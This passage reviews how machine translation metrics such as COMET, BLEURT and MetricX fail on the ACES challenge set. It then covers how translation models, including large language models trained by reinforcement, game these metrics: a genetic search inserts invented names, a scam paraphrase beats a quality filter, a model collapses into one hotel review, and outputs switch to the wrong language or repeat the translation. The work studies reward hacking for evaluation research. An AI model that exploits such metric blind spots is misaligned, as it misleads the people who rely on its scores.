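| Metric | Numbers, names and other wrong words | Antonyms and other real-world knowledge | Omission | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
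| **WMT 2022, with reference** | | | | |
| BLEU | −0.420 | −0.768 | 0.435 | 0.748 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.142 | 0.401 | 0.810 | 0.437 |
| COMET-20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.808 | 0.437 |
| COMET-22 | 0.461 | 0.574 | 0.806 | 0.333 |
| MetricX XXL, DA | 0.541 | 0.691 | 0.832 | 0.303 |
| MetricX XXL, DA and MQM | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.534 | −0.099 |
| **WMT 2022, QE** | | | | |
| COMET-QE | 0.303 | 0.322 | 0.397 | −0.538 |
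| CometKiwi | 0.493 | 0.582 | 0.830 | 0.361 |
| **WMT 2023, with reference** | | | | |
| MetricX-23 | 0.663 | 0.766 | 0.568 | −0.027 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.413 | −0.119 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.566 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.311 |
| **WMT 2023, QE** | | | | |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.604 | 0.654 | 0.678 | 0.045 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.535 | 0.683 | 0.828 | 0.361 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.037 |

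Results from the two years are not strictly comparable. Unchanged metrics gave different results in 2023 on about 7 per cent of the examples, possibly because the organizers handled quotation marks differently. A baseline that assigned random scores got about −0.12 on most kinds of error in 2023, so values near that level are no better than guessing.

### Wrong numbers, names and dates

COMET-20 ordered only about 51 per cent of the pairs in the first column correctly. A likely reason is that many of the incorrect translations copy the reference almost exactly. *ACES* isolates this effect with three levels of difficulty. As the wording of the good translation becomes less like the reference and that of the incorrect one becomes more like it, τ falls for both reference-based and QE metrics, but much more steeply for the reference-based ones.

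A smaller test used errors from real machine translations, such as one that gave a feathered bird of prey "crumbs like the Velociraptor" instead of claws. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou corrected each error twice, once with the word in the reference ("claws") and once with a synonym ("talons"). When the correct translation used the synonym, τ for reference-based metrics fell by 0.22 on average, while τ for QE metrics rose by 0.04. Part of the reference-based metrics' scores evidently came from matching the reference's words rather than its meaning.

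BLEU scores −0.420 on ACES, which means it puts 29 per cent of pairs in the right order. Yet in the German–English experiments, MBR decoding produced fewer wrong numbers with BLEU than with either version of COMET. The results differ because ACES includes near-copies of the reference with a mistake in them, which BLEU rewards for the overlap, while a pool of samples contains no such copies. So a poor score on ACES does not predict that a metric will select wrong numbers in MBR decoding.

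Learned metrics with larger models and more training data generally did better. MQM ratings also seem to have helped MetricX. The XXL model scored 0.541 when trained only on DA ratings and 0.713 when trained on a mixture of DA and MQM ratings. The smaller XL model scored 0.493 and 0.677, respectively. Among the COMET versions, the MQM one chose the most wrong numbers, but given the MetricX results, MQM ratings in themselves are unlikely to be the cause.

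COMET-22 scored 0.461 on this group in 2022 but only 0.113 in 2023. The 2022 entry combined a model trained on DA ratings with one trained on both DA and MQM ratings. The 2023 baseline may have been only one of these models, which would explain the drop, but Moghe and colleagues do not discuss it.

A few of the tests are very hard. For a German source that mentions 100 feet, the good translation says 30.5 metres and an incorrect one says 100 metres. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou concede that current metrics cannot handle such conversions, and included them as a target for later metrics. These tests lower the scores in the first column, although a translation system that leaves units unchanged would never need to convert them.

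### Negation and reversed meaning

A translation can reverse the meaning of a sentence by losing a "not", adding one, or replacing a word with its opposite. ACES tests the last of these. For verbs, its designers wrote pairs by hand:

- Source: "Ich hasste jedes Stück der Schule!"
- Reference: "I hated every bit of school!"
- Good translation: "I loathed every bit of school!"
- Incorrect translation: "I loved every bit of school!"

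Both translations differ from the reference in one word, so BLEU gives them the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. This helps explain why BLEU's τ for the whole real-world group is so low, at −0.768. A learned metric has to recognize that "loathed" is close to "hated" and that "loved" is not. This is difficult for networks trained to predict hidden words, because opposites occur in similar contexts.

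Newer metrics did better on the real-world group. COMET-20 got 63 per cent of it right, COMET-22 79 per cent and MetricX-23 88 per cent. The group's 2,948 examples mix antonyms with other tests, such as whether a metric accepts "pet" for "dog" but not "labrador", so these averages show only roughly how well metrics detect reversed meaning. Some of the noun antonyms are also doubtful, because a script took them from the WordNet dictionary without choosing the sense that fits the sentence.

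Another group of examples in ACES uses pairs of English sentences that share much of their wording but contradict each other or make different claims. For the reference "Real noise appeals to the old", the good translation has "attracts the elderly", and the incorrect one is "Real noise appeals to the young and appalls the old." Other incorrect translations swap facts. In one reference, a man was an invited speaker in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936, and the incorrect translation swaps Oslo and Zurich. On a set of such rearranged sentences, Moghe and colleagues report an average τ of 0.05 for reference-based metrics and 0.24 for QE metrics, or about 52 and 62 per cent of pairs in the right order. Both results are poor, since guessing would put 50 per cent in the right order.

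None of the tests that *ACES* describes simply inserts or deletes a "not". The same difficulty applies, though, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a German leaflet says a medicine must not be taken with alcohol:

- Reference: "The medicine must not be taken with alcohol."
- Good translation: "You must not take this medicine together with alcohol."
- Incorrect translation: "The medicine must be taken with alcohol."

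All seven words of the incorrect translation occur in the reference, in the same order, while only five of the nine words in the good translation occur there. To rank the pair correctly, a reference-based metric has to deduct more for one missing word than for extensive rewording. A QE metric avoids this problem by comparing each translation with the German source, but it has to find the negation in another language.

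There is less direct evidence on negation. *ACES* mentions a 2020 challenge set on negation and sentiment, but says that the earlier sets covered only pairs of widely used languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) states that neural metrics and metrics based on word sequences are widely reported to misjudge whether a translation keeps the polarity of its source. It cites work from 2021 for this and does not retest the claim. Its experiments therefore use COMET and CometKiwi only to measure general quality, and a large language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, labels the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated.

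With that judge, the paper finds that multilingual language models translate negated sentences accurately, though slightly less accurately than affirmative ones. If so, strong systems will seldom drop a negation, and metrics will seldom need to detect this error, though it still matters to users when it occurs.

A related but less visible error is a change in certainty. ACES includes translations that turn "this freedom might end" into "this freedom will end", and a reader without the source has no reason to suspect the second version.

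### Missing and invented content

To create omissions, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou ran a script that removes a phrase from the source sentence and translates both the full and shortened versions. It keeps the two translations only if deleting words from the full one gives the shorter one. The shorter translation then serves as the incorrect translation of the full source. In their example, the full translation mentions a cruise that visits cities on the Danube, and the shorter one leaves out the cities and the river.

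The addition test uses the same material in reverse. The metric receives a source and reference that both lack the phrase, so the full translation adds something the source doesn't support.

Metrics found the omissions quite easily. The average τ in 2022 was 0.713, which means 86 per cent of pairs were in the right order, and the best QE metric ordered 96 per cent correctly. For additions the average was 0.290, or 64 per cent, and several strong metrics did no better than chance. BLEU beat every COMET, BLEURT and MetricX entry on additions because its score falls when extra words lower the share of the translation that matches the reference.

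The two tests are best read together, because a metric that always scored the fuller translation higher would pass every omission test and fail every addition test. HWTSC-TLM, an entry from Huawei, is a language model that is given only the translation, so its results show how close a metric can come to this pattern without any knowledge of the source. The following table converts the scores into the percentage of pairs in which each metric scored the fuller translation higher. Ties slightly distort the percentages.

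| Metric | Fuller translation is correct (omission test) | Fuller translation contains an unsupported phrase (addition test) |
|---|---|---|
| HWTSC-TLM, translation only | 67 | 68 |
| COMET-QE | 70 | 77 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 71 | 56 |
| MetricX-23 | 78 | 51 |
| MetricX XXL, DA and MQM | 77 | 55 |
| MetricX XXL, DA | 92 | 35 |
| COMET-22 (2022 entry) | 90 | 33 |
| CometKiwi (2022 entry) | 92 | 32 |
| BLEU | 72 | 13 |

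HWTSC-TLM chose the fuller translation about two thirds of the time in both tests. It cannot distinguish between source sentences, so the fuller translations probably just read better, and the shortened ones may sometimes sound clipped. COMET-QE did almost the same, choosing the fuller translation slightly more often when that was the wrong choice. Its 70 per cent accuracy on omissions is therefore no evidence that it detects missing content.

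CometKiwi and COMET-22 respond to the source or reference. They scored the fuller translation higher about 90 per cent of the time when it was right, but still did so about a third of the time when it contained an invented phrase.

Metrics trained on MQM ratings did worse on omissions and invented phrases, although they had done better on wrong numbers. When MQM ratings were added to the training data of MetricX XXL, its accuracy on omissions fell from 92 to 77 per cent, and the share of pairs in which it missed an invented phrase rose from 35 to 55 per cent. MetricX XL changed in the same direction. Only two pairs of models were compared, but the results make it unsafe to assume that training a metric on better ratings improves its detection of every error.

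*ACES* tests subtler invented details by replacing a noun with a more specific one, such as "car" with "BMW". COMET-20 scored 0.314 on these pairs. MetricX-23 scored 0.790 in the later study, so it was far better at rejecting unsupported detail in single words than in whole phrases.

### Fluent text that says something else

Reference-based metrics can also give a high score to a fluent translation with the wrong meaning when the reference is ambiguous. The German source "Was heisst 'Brühe'?" is about broth, but "stock" in the English reference "What does 'stock' mean?" could refer to broth or shares. ACES includes one translation with "vegetable stock" and another with "penny stock", and only the source shows that the first is correct.

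Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou ran several tests of this sort, including one in which the German source specifies a female baker and the English reference has only "the baker". On average, COMET-22 got 67 per cent right and CometKiwi 84 per cent. MetricX-23 compares the translation with the reference and makes little or no use of the source in these tests. For the ambiguous English "since", it always scored "from the time" higher than "because", whichever meaning the source had. Its average τ was 0.001, compared with 0.643 for one MetricX-23 variant that uses no reference.

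This weakness matters more in MBR decoding, where the references are samples from the translation model. These samples may share an ambiguity or a misreading, and a metric that gives little weight to the source will not correct it.

Fluent text in the wrong language is another difficult case. ACES pairs a machine translation into the requested language, for example Spanish, with a human translation into another language, such as Catalan. MetricX-23 scored the translation in the requested language higher in only 26 per cent of these pairs, MetricX-23-QE in only 15 per cent, and BLEURT in 77 per cent. For QE metrics, the test is partly unfair, because their input might not specify the target language and the Catalan sentence may well be the better translation of the source. Many of these metrics use encoders that represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. This helps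 with languages that have few ratings, but makes the metrics less likely to penalize a translation into the wrong language.

The evidence is more reassuring for text unrelated to the source. In the earlier sensitivity analysis, COMET's DA version deducted more than one standard deviation of human scores for a random sentence. Most of the meaning errors in ACES are harder to detect because the incorrect translation stays on the subject.

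### How much the metrics deduct

The sensitivity scores show which correct rankings depend on small differences. This table lists them alongside τ for metrics in the 2023 results. Each deduction is a fraction of the interquartile range of that metric's ordinary scores.

| Metric | Real-world knowledge: τ | Deduction | Omission: τ | Deduction | Addition: τ | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
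| BLEURT-20 | 0.388 | 0.048 | 0.812 | 0.314 | 0.435 | 0.094 |
| CometKiwi | 0.577 | 0.316 | 0.918 | 0.618 | 0.536 | 0.196 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.708 | 0.358 | 0.786 | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.070 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.766 | 0.491 | 0.568 | 0.184 | −0.027 | 0.001 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.654 | 0.955 | 0.678 | 0.410 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.268 | 1.814 | 0.281 | 1.132 | 0.037 | 0.584 |

BLEURT ranks 69 per cent of the real-world pairs correctly, but its average deduction for the error is less than a twentieth of the interquartile range of its scores. Among varied candidates, a translation with the error could easily outscore a correct one by being slightly more fluent. Both versions of MetricX-23 deduct almost nothing for an invented phrase, so using them to choose candidates should remove very few invented phrases.

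The two measures can also rank errors differently. Moghe and colleagues found that wrong pronouns and connectives were the easiest mistranslations for metrics to detect by τ and the hardest by sensitivity. Metrics usually score the correct translation higher in these pairs, but by a small margin.

Dividing the deductions by each metric's interquartile range is meant to put all metrics on one scale, but a metric that gives most WMT translations nearly the same score has a small range, which makes its deductions look large. This may explain part of GEMBA-MQM's lead.

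### Metrics built on large language models

GEMBA-MQM uses GPT-4 to mark errors in a translation and their severity, then converts the marks into a score. It had low τ values throughout the 2023 results but the largest deductions for most errors. Both results could occur if GPT-4 often marks no error in either translation, which produces a tie and counts as a failure, but the deduction is large when it does mark one.

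Ties certainly hurt its predecessor, GEMBA-DA, which prompts a model for a score from 0 to 100. Moghe and colleagues found that it gave only seven different scores across all of ACES. Its τ was −0.281 for omissions and −0.235 for additions with a reference, and −0.568 and −0.794 without one. Two smaller open models, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, did worse overall than metrics that count matching words. Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not help in preliminary tests.

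All of these models are now several generations old. Moghe and colleagues also warn that language models may have seen the public datasets behind ACES during training, which could make later results look better than they are. The newest overall comparison, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), reports that large language models are strong at ranking whole translation systems, but that reference-based baseline metrics beat them on individual segments. The segment-level result is the relevant one for decoding, which chooses between translations of a single segment. The paper also reports that it remains difficult to detect errors accurately while balancing missed errors against false alarms.

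The 2025 challenge sets cover conditions that earlier sets neglected. WMT's 2026 task page lists SSA-MTE, which covers African languages, and MSLC25, which covers low-quality translations, empty strings and language variants. An earlier version, MSLC23, used output of low, medium and high quality, because developers often test metrics on good translations and later apply them to poor ones, such as the raw samples in MBR decoding.

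### The limits of errors chosen in advance

τ measures how a metric handles an error when it occurs, and says nothing about how often it occurs. A script can replace "hated" with "loved" in a thousand sentences, but a strong translation system may almost never do so. The opposite can also happen, if a system often makes a mistake that no designer thought of. Some of the ACES tests come closer to real output. Its designers checked machine translations in four language pairs for invented words, overly literal phrases and untranslated words, and used the errors they found. But they wrote the corrected versions by hand, so even these pairs are unlike the candidates in a sampled pool.

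ACES has the widest coverage for English–German and English–French, and it contains many more examples of errors that a script can generate than of errors that require manual work. Its overall score weights omissions, additions and most mistranslations five times as heavily as untranslated text or wrong-language output. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou base the weights on MQM severities but caution against ranking metrics by this score.

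Damaged translations are most useful for following up errors that researchers have already seen in translations selected with a metric. ACES edits numbers and names as Amrhein and Sennrich did after finding wrong numbers and names in translations selected with COMET. Its nonsense-word test, which swaps part of a word to produce sentences about the "ins production" of films, covers a type of error that the two researchers had noticed but not counted.

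## Searching and training for high scores until the translations fail

MBR decoding and QE reranking can only pick from translations that a system has already produced, and a challenge set contains only the errors its designers thought of. Researchers can avoid both limits by editing translations word by word as long as the metric's score keeps rising, or by retraining the translation model so that its output scores higher.

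### A genetic search for high scores

Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Each member of the population was an English translation of one Czech sentence. The algorithm stored it as a list of tokens with an empty slot after each one, so that words could come and go. For every sentence the search worked like this:

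1. The translation model produced 20 translations by beam search and 20 by sampling. Fifty copies of each made a starting population of 2,000.
2. The metric under test scored every translation. This score is the translation's fitness.
3. The algorithm compared each translation with two others drawn at random, and the best of the three became a parent. High-scoring translations therefore had many offspring and poor ones had few.
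4. In about one pair of parents in ten, the algorithm cut both at the same random position and swapped everything after the cut (crossover).
5. It then replaced a few tokens at random, and more rarely added or deleted one (mutation). On average, less than one token per translation changed.
6. The offspring replaced their parents, and steps 2 to 5 ran again, for 300 generations in all.

This requires scoring candidates up to 600,000 times per sentence, whereas Amrhein and Sennrich chose from 100 candidates. Jon and Bojar tested only the first 150 sentences of WMT's 2018 news test, because these took five days on one graphics processor with the most demanding fitness function.

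To look for flaws in a metric, they let the mutations draw on a general English word list, so that any word could enter any translation. They also gave the reference-based metrics the human reference. They then called a sentence an adversarial example for the metric *O* if its score rose while a held-out metric *H* fell:

$$O_{\text{end}} > O_{\text{start}} + 0.001 \quad \text{and} \quad H_{\text{end}} < H_{\text{start}} - 0.001$$

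Here "start" is the best translation in the original pool and "end" is the winner after 300 generations. The held-out metric was UniTE, a learned metric from a different team that can compare a translation with the source, the reference or both.

| Metric used as fitness | Sentences whose score rose | Of these, sentences that UniTE scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, QE version | 148 | 142 |
| COMET, reference-based DA version | 128 | 57 |
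| BLEU | 150 | 113 |

### Invented names and rare words

Some of the translations that the search produced with the QE version of COMET are nonsense. The table shows four of them.

| Best translation at the start | QE-COMET | UniTE | Translation after the search | QE-COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model was killed by chef. | 0.28 | 0.70 | Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier | 0.64 | −1.22 |
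| It is intimate. | 0.64 | 1.05 | Npaktos intimate | 0.81 | −0.17 |
| He said he felt an adrenaline rush. | 0.61 | 0.72 | Manilius nunks demised he felt adrenaline | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| The woman murdered is model Sally Anne Bowman. | 0.39 | 0.58 | The woman murdered is Worsham model Nikoletta Millay Dawkins | 0.55 | −1.05 |

The translations repeatedly add names that nothing in the Czech supports, add adjectives and adverbs that make the statement more specific, use very unusual words that raise the score, and drop the final punctuation. Jon and Bojar could not tell whether the metric gives higher scores to longer text or to specific-sounding text. Length can't be the whole explanation, since "Npaktos intimate" has fewer words than the sentence it replaced. The additions fit the ACES result in which COMET-QE usually scored the fuller translation higher, even when the extra phrase was unsupported.

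The wrong name for the murdered woman is a worse error for a user than the molluscs, because the sentence with the wrong name still reads like news. The search also changed "the US" to "Scotland" in a sentence about travel advice, and the score rose from 0.54 to 0.58. It changed several words at once, so the rise can't be attributed to the country alone.

The search found far fewer such cases with reference-based COMET. In one, the translation model had translated the Czech "po Moravě" ("around Moravia") as "of Moray" in a sentence about a bike tour. The search changed the place name to Christiania, which raised the COMET score from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowered the UniTE score from 0.58 to 0.07. MBR decoding had already exposed this weakness with names, but here COMET had a human reference for comparison.

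The gap between the two versions matters because they correlate about equally well with human ratings of ordinary translations, so those correlations would not have warned a developer who used the QE version to choose output. The most likely reason for the gap is that the reference-based version can compare an invented name with a reference in the same language, where it has no counterpart, while the QE version can only compare it with the source text in another language.

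The search still raised the average COMET score, from 0.585 to 0.601, when Jon and Bojar replaced the human reference with the model's own translations, as in MBR decoding, and again allowed any English word. UniTE barely changed (0.341 before, 0.339 after). The QE search raised its own metric from 0.384 to 0.551 but lowered UniTE from 0.327 to −0.326.

They also deliberately attacked the QE version. They had ChatGPT write 40 paraphrases of a message urging the reader to invest in a company called Adversarial LLC and send money to its bank account. These paraphrases were the starting population for all 150 sentences, whatever the Czech said. For 13 sentences, the search ended with a version of the message that scored higher than the system's real translation. In the ten cases they print, the real translation had a negative score, and several of the sources are fragments such as "In our waters".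 A filter that passes only high-scoring translations would probably have stopped most of these messages, but one that compares candidates would have let them through.

### Another metric as the judge

No human rated the translations that the search produced. That hardly matters for the nonsense above, but the counts of 142 and 57 depend entirely on UniTE. Jon and Bojar concede that UniTE is not independent of COMET, since the two have similar architectures and training data. If both fail to penalize a wrong name, both scores rise and the sentence doesn't count as adversarial.

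Their own results show how much the choice of held-out metric matters. In one run with the QE version, the mutations used words from a Czech–English dictionary. BLEU fell from 30.1 for the system's ordinary output to 13.2, BLEURT from 0.71 to 0.60 and UniTE from 0.30 to 0.03. The MQM version of COMET, also held out, went only from 0.0399 to 0.0398, although it dropped to 0.0342 for translations that the search had optimized for chrF. A researcher who relied on the MQM version alone would have concluded that the search did almost no harm.

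The count may also be too high. A fall of 0.001 is enough to be counted, and UniTE scores in these examples range from about −1.3 to 1.1, so some of the 57 cases for reference-based COMET may be noise. A falling score may also exaggerate the damage. Huang and Baldwin's *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* compared how metrics and human raters responded to translations with altered words and characters. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tended to penalize the altered translations too heavily. The paper did not test UniTE, which may have the same tendency.

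These objections weaken the comparison between the two versions of COMET less than they weaken either count, because both counts rely on UniTE and are affected by its errors. But the comparison used only 150 news sentences in one language pair, so it would be worth repeating on a larger and more varied set.

### Training a translation model on the metric

A genetic search leaves the translation model as it was. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, changed the model. They first trained ordinary translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then continued the training with a method called minimum risk training, once for each metric. It minimizes the expected loss

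$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{\hat y \in Y(x)} P(\hat y \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\hat y, y)$$

where *x* is a source sentence, *y* its reference, θ the model's weights and *Y(x)* a set of 12 translations that the model produces by beam search. The loss Δ falls as the metric's score rises. Suppose that Δ is one minus the score, that the model gives probability 0.9 to a correct translation scoring 0.70, and that it gives 0.1 to a wrong one scoring 0.87. The risk is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.283. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.147, so training moves probability towards the wrong translation.

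MBR decoding uses the same kind of scores, but its candidates always come from the same model. During training, each step changes the model that produces the next 12 translations, so the output can drift far from anything the original model would have produced.

Yan and colleagues used six metrics: BLEU, BLEURT, an MQM version of COMET, UniTE (both with and without the source), BERTScore and BARTScore. The last two need no human ratings. BERTScore matches the tokens of the translation and the reference by their encoder vectors, and BARTScore uses the probability that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to the text. In each run, the researchers kept the model from the point where the metric it was training on peaked, and recorded how all the other metrics had changed.

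Most runs were uneventful. The BLEURT runs were not, and the result depended heavily on the language:

| Direction | Training steps to highest BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | UniTE, reference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15% | −100% | −435% | −423% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29% | −97% | −349% | −466% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2% | −51% | −8% | −10% |
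| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | +3% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +2% | −7% | +12% | +19% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | +1% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means a positive score became negative. On German, BLEURT scores improved clearly while the translations lost all overlap with the references.

### One hotel review for every source sentence

The English–German model had stopped translating and instead produced a German hotel review for many sources. The review begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (the hotel's location was basically excellent), praises the staff, and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Two versions of it, differing only in one capital letter, made up 689 and 386 of the 3,003 test outputs, or 36 per cent together.

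Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. The reference had little effect on BLEURT's score for the review, which was 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." By comparison, the ordinary Czech–English output in Jon and Bojar's experiment averaged 0.71 on the same version of BLEURT.

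None of the earlier methods would have found it. No sampled pool for a news sentence would contain a hotel review, and ACES does not test whether a metric accepts one fixed sentence as a translation of everything. Training reached it gradually, over thousands of steps, presumably by reinforcing whatever small feature of the German output BLEURT overrated at each stage.

Training with BARTScore also failed, but produced a different kind of text. From German to English, BARTScore improved by 39 per cent, COMET fell by 548 per cent, and the most frequent outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated more than ten times. When Yan and colleagues trained with a variant that scores only how probable the reference is, given the translation, the model produced universal suffixes, strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

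### Frequent sentences in the training text

To explain why the model produces a hotel review, Yan and colleagues looked through its English–German training text, a collection from WMT 2014, and found many hotel reviews with very similar wording, such as "The room was clean and comfortable." They argue that a model that has seen such sentences often enough can easily produce them, whatever the source is. They suggest that BLEURT's failure to penalize the sentence has the same origin, because its rating data and its automatically generated data ultimately draw on the same sort of text.

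The first half of the argument convincingly explains which sentence the model ended up producing, but not why it collapsed. The German–English model learned from the same collection in reverse, with the reviews on the English side, and its BLEURT score peaked after 100 steps without harm to the translations. So frequent sentences in the translation data are not enough to cause a collapse. The metric must also overrate them, as BLEURT evidently did in German but not in English.

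The claim about BLEURT's own training data has less support. The original BLEURT's artificial examples came from Wikipedia, and its ratings came from WMT, whose test sets are largely news. Yan and colleagues do not show that the later version they used was trained on hotel reviews, and they did not test the claim directly by removing the reviews and training again. English to Chinese is another difficulty. That model learned from a different collection, and BLEURT rose even more there, but they print no Chinese output to show whether it also resembled something frequent in the training text. A simpler reading of the table is that BLEURT is much better at judging English than other languages. Both readings could be true, and no experiment separates them.

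They attribute the collapse under BARTScore to the metric's design. A score based on how easily a language model generates a text will favour text that is easy to predict, such as a repeated word. That explains the repetition and the suffixes, but not why the word was "Mallorca". The word looks like another trace of travel text, so corpus frequency may have contributed to this collapse as well. The design alone doesn't guarantee a collapse, since from Finnish to English BARTScore gained only 1.2 per cent and no other metric fell by more than 8 per cent.

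### Are COMET and UniTE safer?

Neither metric collapsed in any of the six directions. Training on COMET from English to German raised COMET by 13 per cent, UniTE by about 10 per cent and BLEURT slightly. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the two metrics may be more robust, but they do not test why.

Access to the source sentence can't explain why UniTE held up and BLEURT didn't, since UniTE also held up when it read only the translation and the reference, as BLEURT does. The encoder is a more likely explanation, because COMET and UniTE both build on the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, whereas BLEURT builds on the English BERT. But Yan and colleagues found particularly strong correlations between metrics with the same underlying encoder (COMET with UniTE, and BLEURT with BERTScore), so UniTE's high scores for translations from systems trained on COMET are weaker evidence of quality than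 they seem. BLEU, the metric least like them, fell in all six translation directions when the training used COMET or UniTE, by 3 to 39 per cent. The drop could come from freer wording or lost content, and human raters would be needed to tell which.

Another possibility is that the training didn't go far enough. Every COMET and UniTE run peaked within 800 steps, while the two BLEURT runs that collapsed took 3,500 and 5,750 steps.

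*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published the following year, did find failures in this family. It trained models on QE metrics, so it could use text that nobody had translated. The model produced eight translations of each source sentence and then trained on the one the metric scored highest. This cycle ran 10 to 20 times. With a QE version of COMET as the reward, the score kept rising while BLEURT eventually fell in three of four settings. Similar failures appeared with the MQM-trained QE version and with UniTE restricted to the source.

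Translations into the wrong language were among the main errors. For a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky, the correct English translation scored 2.84, while a German translation, "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:", scored 4.58. Such outputs were rare at first. After a few were selected for their high metric scores, the model trained on them and produced more, and the error rate rose sharply late in training.

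Even reference-based COMET gave misleading results when He and colleagues trained NLLB, a multilingual translation model, to score highly on the QE version of COMET. They did this for four translation directions with little training data. On average, reference-based COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 and BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1. When He and colleagues read the output, they found severe wrong-language errors. COMET rose even though the human reference was in the right language. Jon and Bojar's experiment could not have revealed this problem because all its candidates were made of English words.

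BLEURT was the more reliable evaluation metric in this study, even though it is the one with the universal translation. A blind spot in a held-out metric does little harm as long as nothing pushes the translations towards that blind spot.

### Language models trained on learned metrics

Training of this kind became common once translation shifted to large language models. *RIVAL* (2025) lists several systems from 2025 alone, including one that uses XCOMET to assign rewards to individual tokens. The failures have changed as the models have.

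In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate among 101 languages, using only text without translations. The reward came from MetricX-24 in QE mode. At each step the model produced eight translations of a sentence, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. One model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, wrote 7.67 per cent of its translations in the wrong language before this training and 92.43 per cent afterwards. In one example, an English sentence about USA Gymnastics was translated into Korean instead of Chinese, and MetricX gave it a penalty of only 2.36 out of 25. ACES had already found this weakness in MetricX-23, which usually scored a translation in the wrong language higher than one in the requested language.

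They also found an error that nobody had reported for earlier metrics. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, began to translate the sentence, add a label meaning "Chinese translation", and repeat the translation. It did this in every output in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid design of MetricX-24 and XCOMET, which read all the texts as one input whether or not there is a reference. If the output contains the translation twice, the metric may treat the second copy as a human reference that matches the first exactly. In the example they print, the repeated Chinese sentence omits the word "gymnastics", but its penalty is only 2.91. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by scoring the same output with a metric that has no reference mode. The larger models they trained, with 8 billion parameters, did not do this.

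Using one model for both kinds of scoring made the metric more useful but also gave it a weakness that the earlier QE metrics could not have had. The models in this experiment also produced other failures, including over-long translations and English paraphrases of the English source.

*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. It trained models on COMET and CometKiwi alone, and BLEU fell quickly while the learned scores stayed high. It attributes the fall to vague paraphrases and copied source words. Vague wording is hard to detect with any method described so far, because a vague translation contains no wrong word. But BLEU also falls for good paraphrases, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the translations became worse.

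Not every odd output in such training reveals a blind spot in the metric. *R1-T1* (2025) describes a reward with one part for following a required output format and another for the translation's COMET score. It points out that if the COMET score is lower than the format reward, the model may write in the wrong format to avoid the lowest possible reward. This problem comes from how the two parts were combined, and COMET may still be scoring the translations accurately.

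### Word-level constraints and other checks

Yan and colleagues thought that sentence-level scores let the model neglect individual words, so they added a term that depends on every word. Ordinary translation training uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss, which increases whenever the model gives a low probability to a token of the reference. They mixed it with the minimum risk loss:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{NLL}}$$

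For English-to-German translation with BLEURT as the metric, λ of 0.4 or 0.6 worked best. BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable, while COMET and UniTE rose. Training now heavily penalizes a model that produces a hotel review in place of a news sentence, because such a model gives almost no probability to the words of the reference.

Their other remedy was to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET avoided the collapse, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent. To check for universal translations, they measured the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when no sentence occurs twice. For 3,003 sentences the maximum is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits. The model trained on BLEURT alone reached 6.58 bits, about the entropy of 96 equally frequent sentences. Both models trained on two metrics reached 11.55 bits.

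The mixed loss constrains the translation model, though Yan and colleagues describe it as making the metrics more robust. BLEURT would still give the hotel review 0.87, and anybody who optimized for BLEURT alone would find the review again. The mixed loss also needs references, and it pulls the output back towards their exact wording.

Still, combining metrics helped in other experiments, where a translation had to score well on metrics that make different errors. Jon and Bojar ran their genetic search without references and compared its output with plain MBR selection from the starting pool. When the fitness function was reference-based COMET alone, UniTE scores rose for 23 per cent of the sentences and fell for 32 per cent. When it was the sum of COMET, its QE version and BLEU, they rose for 43 per cent and fell for 35 per cent. *Translation with Thought* likewise found that learned and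 string-based scores rose together once BLEU was part of the reward.

He et al. excluded any candidate that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length. In the NLLB experiment on languages with little data, this raised the average BLEURT score from 41.4 to 65.9, above the 59.4 the model scored before any training on the metric. The rule catches only these two problems, and they warn that it misses hallucinated content and that automatic language identification is unreliable for very rare languages.

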